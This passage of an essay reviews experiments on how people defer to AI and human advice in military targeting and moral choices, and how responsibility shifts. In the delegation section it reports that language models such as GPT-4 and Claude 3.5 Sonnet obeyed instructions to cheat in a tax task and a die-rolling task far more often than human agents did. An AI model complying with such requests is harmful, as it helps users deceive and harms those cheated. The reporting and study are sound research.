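Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures. The volunteers weren't soldiers, and the researchers had adjusted the difficulty so that people would be unsure. The study had no human adviser to compare with the robot. By the time the robot gave its opinion, the symbols had disappeared, so volunteers could compare that opinion only with a faint memory. Like the officer who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names, they had too little contrary evidence for their deference to count strictly as automation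 bias.

### Cadets who could check the answer

People in the next experiment could check the advice for themselves. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public, drawn from a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries that two of the researchers had run in 2022. To match the cadets, the researchers kept only survey respondents aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

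Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail, using a guide to the features. After five practice rounds, they did ten real ones, five easy and five hard. In most rounds, they then received a second opinion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still undergoing it, and decided at random whether the advice was right.

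The cadets changed their answers less often than the public, but the size of the difference depends on what one counts.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after any advice, according to the paper's tables | 14% | 23% |
| Changed their answer after any advice, according to its text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
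| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easy rounds in which the AI was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first two rows seem to describe the same thing, but their figures differ by a factor of about two, and Kahn and colleagues don't explain why. In both rows, cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the public.

The third row is the paper's main measure of automation bias. It represents 20 of 516 rounds for the cadets and 143 of 1,592 for the public. Those totals appear to include rounds in which the AI was right, when nobody could have followed wrong advice. The fourth row leaves those rounds out, and both rates are about twice as high. Even these rates probably understate how persuasive wrong advice was, since some people had already made the same mistake as the AI and had no answer to change.

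The figures for algorithm aversion, meaning the rejection of advice that is better than one's own judgment, are harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues report it in 44.4 percent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 percent of the public's, and conclude that people were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. But the AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so if cadets rejected good advice in 229 of 516 rounds, they would have rejected nearly nine in ten correct suggestions. It is more likely that the count includes people who did not reject the advice but already had the right answer, such as a cadet who said "friendly", heard the AI say "friendly" and kept that answer.

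Aversion to machine advice can be deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. If Arkin is also right to suggest that the crew's expectations overrode the system's output, deferring to the machine would have saved everyone on the airliner.

#### Did the cadets believe less?

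The cadets had a lower opinion of AI's accuracy than the public did. When asked whether AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, more of the public agreed than disagreed, by 26.6 percentage points, while more of the cadets disagreed than agreed, by 6.9 points. The cadets also followed AI's mistakes less often, which is consistent with the first view.

The two groups differed in other ways, however. The public answered in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the cadets in 2025. The cadets were also much better at the task. In the unhurried practice rounds they got 77 percent right, while the public got 52 percent, hardly better than guessing between two options. People who are guessing lose little by taking advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, AI knowledge and general attitudes to AI, and still found that cadets were less likely to follow wrong advice. They suggest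 military training may be the reason but acknowledge they can't prove it.

The same analysis found that people's general attitude to AI didn't predict whether they followed its mistakes, but in the drone task, people's opinion of the particular robot did predict deference. These results are compatible if people judge the particular adviser and pay little attention to their general beliefs about machines. Belief in algorithmic objectivity is also general, so this evidence suggests that it has little effect on how people respond to a specific piece of advice.

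Cadets changed their answers in 6.5 percent of rounds with AI advice and 6.1 percent with human advice. For the public, the figures were 12.1 and 11.1 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. The sentence about testing did affect the cadets, who changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when it described the adviser as fully tested and 4.6 percent when it said testing was still under way. It made almost no difference to the young, educated public sample (11.7 and 11.4 percent).

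Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that cadets calibrate their trust well. In ordinary life it would be, because a tested system is usually better than an untested one. In the experiment, though, the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other, which the cadets couldn't have known. They believed what an institution told them about its own equipment, which is a good habit only if the institution is careful and honest.

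### Military personnel and AI targets

Identifying aircraft, as the cadets did, is very different from approving strikes. A University of Haifa project, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, came closer to the decisions officers make. It examined whether military personnel would defer to AI intelligence because of its "perceived objectivity and efficiency", which is almost exactly the first view.

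For *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the system. The gap was widest when the strike would harm many civilians, and it disappeared when participants were given more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

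This is the best experimental evidence against the idea that soldiers find a machine's output especially convincing. The participants were military personnel, the screens resembled those of a real system, and the decision was whether to kill. Participants were also more cautious when more civilians were at risk, which suggests that they still used their moral judgment when the machine advised them.

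Shereshevsky stresses that the result has limits. It compares approval of AI intelligence with approval of human intelligence, but soldiers could approve both too readily. For example, if they approved 90 percent of targets from officers and 80 percent from the machine, they would clearly prefer humans but still let most of the machine's errors through. The researchers call the preference algorithmic aversion, but preferring a human source is a mistake only if the machine is better. People who know they are being studied may also take more care than an officer with thousands of names to review.

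The effect of added detail fits what Israeli analysts told Ori Schwarz, that they wanted a story they could challenge before they would accept a score. According to the study's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, explanations promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the system's recommendations. People may have become better at spotting bad targets, or they may only have thought harder before approving them. A list of suspicious phone calls makes a man look guilty whether he is a militant or an aid worker who has to call militants to get through a checkpoint. To find out whether explanations help, researchers would have to include targets they knew to be wrong and count how many of them participants approved.

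A commenter on Schneier's post who had evidently seen the full paper noted that participants who felt more vengeful toward the adversary approved more strikes. If so, an impersonal source of intelligence doesn't remove anger from the decision, because the person who approves the strike can still be angry. This supports B.'s worry about grieving soldiers but weakens his solution.

Other work on serving officers has measured their attitudes without testing whether they take advice. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about hypothetical AI systems whose features he varied. Officers trusted a system more if it was precise, if people kept some control over it, if it had a nonlethal purpose and if international bodies oversaw it. He argues that this contradicts claims that soldiers defer to machines uncritically.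 The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes a similar survey in which nearly a hundred officers each judged nine such systems. They were a convenience sample and don't represent the American military.

Lushenko defines trust as deciding to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. This definition includes a belief about performance, so his survey can't show that trust is based on something else. But he points out that some people trust AI by proxy, because they have seen others rely on it, and that leaders set the norms their subordinates follow. An officer could therefore rely on a system without forming his own view of its accuracy.

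### Advice about right and wrong

If people follow machines because they think them accurate, machines should have less influence over moral questions, where it is unclear what accuracy would mean. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues studied this in *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) with 62 American military cadets. For three months the cadets ran simulated operations with an adviser that helped them gather intelligence and validate targets. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21.

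The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose how many soldiers and civilians would die. The options ran from sacrificing all the soldiers, with six million deaths in total, to sacrificing all the civilians, with four million. After they had chosen, the adviser recommended minimizing total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. The share of cadets who changed their answer was 48.8 percent with the robot and 47.6 percent with the human. The adviser then recommended the opposite, minimizing civilian deaths, and 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again.

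The two rates are very similar, but the groups were so small that the true difference could be 25 percentage points in either direction. The study also had no group that answered three times without advice, so some of the changes may have come from thinking about the question again.

The second change suggests that cadets hadn't accepted the adviser as an authority on ethics, because an authority should lose its standing when it reverses itself within minutes. They may have treated each recommendation as a reminder of something that mattered, first the total number of deaths and then the innocence of civilians. This fits their written explanations, many of which mentioned numbers or soldiers having signed up to fight. At most 8 percent said anything like "I was just following the adviser". The cadets could also have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted both times. One cadet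 called the robot "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice", granting it cognitive authority on one subject but not the other.

In *What Should (A)I Do*, a University of Regensburg dissertation, Wolff (2026) also found that human and AI advice were about equally persuasive across four studies of moral decisions. When a human and an AI gave conflicting advice, people went by the content of the advice and how helpful they found it, and its source mattered little.

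Giving reasons made a large difference in an experiment with 165 people in Russia, which Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) describe in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*. Participants answered 18 moral dilemmas aloud and on a private form. Before answering 12 of them, they heard answers that went against common moral opinion. One group heard these from people on a video call, all of them actors. A second group heard them from a synthetic voice that they took for an AI, and a third heard the same voice add a sentence or two of philosophical justification.

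The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the human majority did, while the AI that gave bare answers influenced them much less. The human majority mostly changed what people were willing to say. Among people who faced that majority, 56 percent of spoken answers differed from private ones, compared with 2.6 percent among those who heard the AI's reasons. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI's reasons changed people's minds, while the human majority only made them conform. One participant asked, "what is AI going to do to me?" But the human majority gave no reasons, so the AI's arguments may have persuaded people, and the same arguments might have worked just as well coming from a human.

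In interviews, some participants came close to expressing a belief in algorithmic objectivity. One who had heard the AI's reasons thought that it probably had all the moral norms "uploaded into him" and couldn't deviate from them. Another, who had heard only answers without reasons, called it "a soulless machine that mathematically calculates" how many people to save, and trusted it less because of the same coldness that reassured B.

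### Machine, expert or certificate

None of these experiments shows that people follow advice more because it comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues, Tossell and colleagues and Wolff found no clear difference between human and AI advisers, the Israeli personnel preferred human officers, and the drone task had no human adviser. This is a serious problem for the first view if it holds that machines have a special power to make a choice look like a finding. The results are still compatible with a broader version, in which any source that people consider competent can do this, including software, a laboratory or a respected colleague. Algorithms would then matter mainly because they can produce many findings quickly.

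The evidence is stronger for perceived competence. People defer when they are unsure and think the adviser knows more, and they defer more when it gives reasons. A good track record has a similar effect. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This complicates the view that calculation restrains killing. A more accurate system makes fewer errors, but a person reviewing its output may also catch a smaller share of them, so an army can't assume it will get the full benefit of both the machine's accuracy and human review.

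The cadets' response to a claim of testing is the hardest result to assign to one view. A certificate of testing is evidence that an adviser is accurate, so someone who relies on it may believe the advice is accurate, as the first view holds. But it is also evidence that someone responsible for the equipment judged it fit for use, so the user can blame whoever certified it if it fails. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because its single sentence about testing would have given the cadets both a reason to think the adviser accurate and someone to blame.

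Lavender's sample check worked as a certificate of this kind, serving both as evidence of accuracy and as the basis for permission to adopt the lists. Kahn and colleagues doubt the reports that officers had only seconds to review each name, and think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted. They also note that if procedures require soldiers to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior decisions rather than bias in the soldiers. An experiment that finds little automation bias in individuals therefore provides little evidence about an army whose policy is to defer to the machine.

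Certificates could also be useful to leaders who have already decided to strike, as the third view supposes. If trained officers respond to claims of testing, a leader who wants more strikes only needs someone to declare the system reliable, and doesn't have to persuade the officers about each target. The experiments can't test this, because the researchers assigned the advice at random and had no stake in what people decided.

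Researchers could test whether officers follow a system because they believe it is accurate or because it is authorized by giving them the same targets from two systems. They would tell the officers that one system had passed an independent test but did not yet have headquarters' approval, and that the other had approval but no published test results. If officers accepted more targets from the tested system, belief in its accuracy would be the better explanation. If they accepted more from the approved system, they would be relying on the approval, and its accuracy might hardly matter to them.

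## Whether machine advice changes felt responsibility or the sense of having chosen

Of two officers who approve the same target, one might displace responsibility onto the machine and say, "I hardly chose this, and the machine is responsible," while the other might take the machine's output for a finding and say, "I approved it, and there was nothing to choose." Both would probably be less troubled than an officer who thought he had decided to kill a man and might have been wrong. So far, researchers have mostly measured responsibility. To tell the first two officers apart, they would also have to ask whether there had been anything to decide.

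### Cadets with aggressive and cautious AIs

*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino et al., 2025) reports the experiment closest to real targeting work. Military cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of harm to others. Only some trials posed a moral problem. The cadets did one block of trials without help, one with an aggressive AI and one with a conservative AI.

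In the morally hard trials, the AI's input influenced the cadets' decisions. The cadets reported feeling less responsible when they worked with an AI, whether it was aggressive or conservative. An implicit measure of their sense of agency, the feeling of causing events through one's own actions, was higher in the hard trials.

The fall in reported responsibility supports the displacement view. If the cadets had treated the AI's output as a factual finding, they should have kept saying that the decision to attack was theirs. But the displacement view doesn't easily explain why reported responsibility also fell with the conservative AI, which gave the cadets little encouragement to attack and so little need for an excuse. Perhaps they were correctly reporting that something else had contributed to the decision, which a rating scale can't distinguish from making an excuse. The study had no human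 adviser for comparison, so it can't show whether an AI relieves people of more responsibility than a colleague would.

The results for implicit agency and responsibility need not conflict, because they come from different comparisons. Responsibility fell when an AI was present, and implicit agency rose when the case was morally hard. A cadet could feel more involved in hard decisions than in easy ones and still share the responsibility with whatever was advising him.

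### What the timing measure picks up

Researchers use implicit measures because people tend to flatter themselves when asked directly about their agency. In the usual method, a person presses a key, a tone follows within a second, and the person estimates the delay. People judge the delay to be shorter when they press the key voluntarily than when something else, such as a magnetic pulse to the brain, moves their finger. In an early version, people used a rotating clock hand to judge when they pressed the key and when they heard a tone a quarter of a second later. They placed the key press slightly too late and the tone slightly too early. Psychologists call this perceived shortening of the delay intentional binding, and treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

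Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) used this method to study obedience in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*. Volunteers could give another person a painful electric shock for money. In one condition they chose freely, and in the other they followed the experimenter's orders. The researchers expressed each estimate in standard deviations from that person's own average. A lower number means a stronger sense of agency.

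Orders weakened civilian students' sense of agency, with average scores of −0.17 when they chose freely and 0.11 under orders (lower scores mean a stronger sense of agency). Orders made no significant difference to junior cadets, whose sense of agency was already weaker than the civilians' when they chose freely (−0.03). In a second study, senior cadets resembled the civilians (−0.13 when free, 0.09 under orders), while orders again made no significant difference to junior cadets, nor to privates. Because these comparisons are between different people, they can't prove that military training caused the differences. However, junior cadets who stayed in the army had a weaker sense of agency than those who left, so it is unlikely that the senior cadets' results only reflect who stayed.

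The timing measure may be a poor test of whether soldiers displace responsibility. If an officer's orders don't change a junior cadet's estimates, an AI's advice may not change them either, even if the cadet is using the AI as an excuse.

Some psychologists also doubt that the method measures agency at all. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* cites research suggesting that the effect depends on perceived cause and effect, not intention. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* notes that when researchers found an effect of intention, it was rather small. In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, the measure reflected the sense of agency when people worked with each other but not when a person worked with a computer.

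Even a perfect measure of this kind would not settle the dispute, which is about whether an officer thinks his click reflected a decision and, if so, whose. Neither side claims that he doubts his click approved the strike.

### Instructions from people and robots

People's sense of agency seems to weaken when a machine does more of the choosing. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, volunteers supervised a simulated flight and had to steer around other aircraft. Their sense of agency fell as the automation took over more of the task.

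In *Sense of Agency in Individual and Joint Actions*, Barlas (2022) had 60 volunteers press a left or right key, either by their own choice or on instructions from a small humanoid robot or a person. They felt more in control and showed stronger binding when they chose for themselves. It made no difference whether the instructions came from the robot or the person. Barlas told half the volunteers that the robot made its own decisions and the other half that its instructions were preprogrammed, but this made no difference either. A second experiment, in which 48 volunteers pressed keys that changed the expression on a face, had much the same results.

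Cummings's idea of a moral buffer suggests that people should find it easier to hand responsibility to a machine that resembles a colleague. One result of this second experiment does not quite fit that idea, because volunteers who saw the robot as more humanlike felt more control when following its instructions. Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020) reached the opposite conclusion in *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*. So it is still unclear whether treating a machine as a colleague makes people feel less responsible.

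An instruction like "Right!" has command authority but no cognitive authority, because it tells the volunteer what to do but gives them nothing to believe. Barlas's results therefore suggest that orders from a machine weaken the sense of choosing about as much as orders from a person do. They don't show what happens when a machine only supplies a fact and the user decides how to act on it, which is how target scores are supposed to work.

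### Delegating a dishonest act

An officer who approves names from a list is taking advice, whereas a commander who tells a system to produce more targets is delegating, because he lets the system determine how. The best experiments on delegation to AI were conducted outside war and involved small sums of money.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments. In the first, 597 people watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the others had a machine do it, giving it instructions in one of three ways.

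| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The results were very similar in a second study of 801 people, in which delegating was optional. Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who tells a machine to report a six whenever the die shows a one can hardly avoid noticing that this is a lie. Someone who turns a dial toward profit can leave the lying to the machine. (The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, which probably exaggerates the difference, but the main results held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead.)

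A commander who asks for more targets, or lowers a threshold without looking at which names this adds, is in a similar position to the participants with the dial. He gets the result he wants and can say that he never chose the names. The experiment supports the displacement view, since nothing in it suggested that the machine was impartial or had discovered anything. But it is only indirect evidence about conscience. The moral emotions that participants reported showed no clear pattern, so they cheated more without any clear sign of feeling less guilty.

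When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, there was no evidence that they asked AI agents to cheat at the die task more than they asked human agents. In a similar task about tax, they asked AI agents to declare 82.9 percent of their income on average, and human agents 85.0 percent. The agents differed much more in whether they obeyed instructions to cheat. When human agents were told to cheat as much as possible, they did so in roughly 25 to 40 percent of cases, although they lost money by refusing. Language models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, complied in about 60 percent of cases in the tax task and 95 percent in the die task. An army that replaces analysts with software may therefore lose some people who would have refused, even if its commanders feel as responsible as before.

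In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman had each participant divide $10 between themselves and a stranger. Participants could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by sending the stranger a payment code, though this made the experiment take much longer. About 35 percent did so, and they gave the stranger significantly less than those who did not. People who assigned more responsibility to the AI were more likely to use it.

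More generous people were more likely to involve the AI, and Tontrup and Sprigman suggest that this is because they have more guilt to avoid. This is some of the clearest evidence for displacement, because ChatGPT only delivered the money and gave nobody a reason to think that a small gift was fair. It also suggests that people may look for a way to shift responsibility before they act, which evidence about excuses made afterwards can't show.

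This may also happen when people delegate to other people. *Only giving orders?* used the timing measure and found that commanders who ordered someone else to give a shock had a weaker sense of agency than people who chose freely and gave it themselves. A general who passes a decision to his staff might feel something similar to one who passes it to a machine.

### Taking advice and sharing the blame

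Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, examined how people judge others who follow advice. People chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while 40 went to a climate charity. Some first read advice from GPT-4 or from a person. Another 633 Americans then decided how much to punish each kind of choice. They could spend up to 20 of their own points, and each point spent took three from the person they punished.

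On average, participants spent 5.41 points punishing people who had chosen selfishly without any advice. They spent 4.34 if the person had received advice to be selfish and 6.12 if the person had ignored advice to be generous. Selfish advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, whether it came from a human (4.35) or an AI (4.33). When asked to divide the responsibility, participants assigned 38 percent to a human adviser and 36 percent to an AI.

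These results suggest that advice from a machine gives someone a modest license in the eyes of others, about as much as advice from a person does. However, the advice only recommended a choice, and the people who did the punishing never read it. They also knew that the AI wrote by predicting the next word, which would not have made it seem authoritative.

Leib and colleagues cite their own earlier experiment, in which people felt the same degree of shared responsibility whether the advice came from an AI or a human. They also cite research in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred human advisers to algorithms. If it were easier to shift blame onto a machine than onto a person, these managers should have preferred the algorithms.

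Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, go further and argue that people take more responsibility when working with an AI than with another person. In four studies with 1,801 participants, people read about a team at a bank that had made a serious mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. The team was either two people or a person and an AI, and nothing in the story showed which of them was at fault. In the third study, participants who imagined being on the team assigned themselves 59 percent of the responsibility if their partner was an AI and 48 percent if it was a person. In the fourth study, the figures were 56 and 45 percent.

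Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect occurs because people think an AI has little freedom to act differently. In their second study, this belief accounted for a little under half of the effect. A surgeon wouldn't hold a scanner responsible for an operation for a similar reason.

This result may not contradict what Salatino and colleagues found, because the two studies made different comparisons. The cadets felt less responsible with an AI than when working alone. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one and had no condition in which people worked alone. Their participants still assigned the AI more than 40 percent of the responsibility. People may feel most responsible when they act alone, less so with an AI, and least of all with another person. That pattern would be consistent with people shifting responsibility onto machines, but it would suggest that they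 shift more onto colleagues. However, Nyilasy and colleagues' participants only imagined a mistake at a bank, and a person who has approved a real strike has much more to excuse.

The explanations cadets gave Tossell and colleagues fit neither view very well. After the first recommendation, 20 percent of cadets with a robot adviser mentioned trusting or relying on it, compared with 14 percent of those with a human adviser. Far more gave their own reasons. One said that killing only civilians "would make me a monster". These cadets talked as if they had faced a real choice and made it themselves. But the adviser had openly recommended a moral trade-off, which is much harder to mistake for a fact than a name on a list is.

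### Seeing less to blame

Research on discrimination gives the other view some of its best support. Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) found that people expect algorithms to apply rules without regard to whom they are judging. As a result, people think an algorithm is less likely than a human to be biased, and they are less willing to act against an outcome that may be discriminatory when an algorithm produced it. Members of groups that suffer discrimination make the same assumption. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues report a similar difference in moral anger in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*.

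Bonezzi and Ostinelli's participants saw less to blame anyone for, because they believed the outcome came from equal treatment. This is an effect of algorithmic objectivity, not of displacing blame from a manager to a machine. If a list of suspected militants contained far more men from one district than another, an officer with the same belief might conclude that the district had more militants and never ask whether the army had watched that district more closely.

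These findings are weak evidence about an officer's conscience, because the participants were judging decisions that others had made and had no guilt of their own to avoid. The findings show that impersonal rules can make an outcome seem fair, but not that this helps anyone to kill.

### An experiment that could separate the views

The following experiment is a proposal, and its predictions are inferred from the four views. Serving officers would review possible targets on screens like those in the Israeli *Black Box Warfare* study. As in Holbrook and colleagues' drone task, each officer would give an opinion before seeing any advice, so the researchers would know who already wanted the strike.

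The researchers would then assign the officers at random to different kinds of advice. Half would receive it as an order, such as "Headquarters requires you to engage this man." The other half would receive it as information, such as "This man belongs to an armed group." Within each half, some officers would see only a computed score, while the others would also see a list of the choices behind it, including who counted as a member and where the threshold was. The researchers would tell every officer the same accurate error rate. Another group would decide without advice.

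After each approval, the officers would say whether anyone could reasonably have decided otherwise. That is a better question than "Did you have a choice?", because an officer obeying an order and one who saw only a finding could both answer no to the latter. They would also rate their own responsibility, the system's and their headquarters' on separate scales, because Leib and colleagues warn that a single scale may encourage people to treat responsibility as a fixed amount to divide. Later, the officers would learn that one of the men they had approved was a civilian, and would report any guilt, regret or anger at the system.

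| View | What should have the largest effect | Could anyone have decided otherwise? | Who is responsible? | After learning of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs make a choice look like a finding | A score alone, given as information | No | "I am" | Regret but little guilt |
| Displacement of responsibility | An order | Yes | The system or headquarters | Anger at them and little guilt |
| Numbers justify earlier decisions | Having wanted the strike already | Yes | "I am", at least in private | The officer cites the score in defense |
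| Impersonal calculation restrains killing | Accurate advice, in any form | Yes | "I am" | Regret, as after any careful mistake |

The most informative comparison would be between officers who saw only the score and officers who also saw the choices behind it, with both groups given the score as information. If seeing the choices made officers more likely to say that someone could have decided otherwise, and made them feel guiltier about the civilian, but didn't change how much they blamed the system, the result would be hard to explain as displacement. The researchers would need to check how confident each officer was about the target, because a list of choices might also make the score seem less reliable.

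If orders reduced the officers' sense of responsibility and hiding the choices had no further effect, displacement would be enough to explain the results, and Bandura's list would not need a ninth mechanism. It is also possible that officers who saw nothing to decide would nearly always hold the system responsible too, in which case the two views would describe much the same state of mind.

To test whether officers use scores as justifications, the researchers could also collect some answers anonymously and others in a form that a commander would read. An officer who took responsibility in private but cited the score to his commander would be using it to justify himself to others. To test whether calculation restrains killing, the researchers would need to include advice against striking and count how often angry officers called off a strike because of it.

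The researchers could also offer the officers a chance to check the other names they had approved. An officer who had stifled a doubt, as Clifford's shipowner did, would probably decline.

The officers would know that no one would die in this experiment. Taking responsibility for an imaginary death is easy, so they might claim more responsibility than they would after a real strike.
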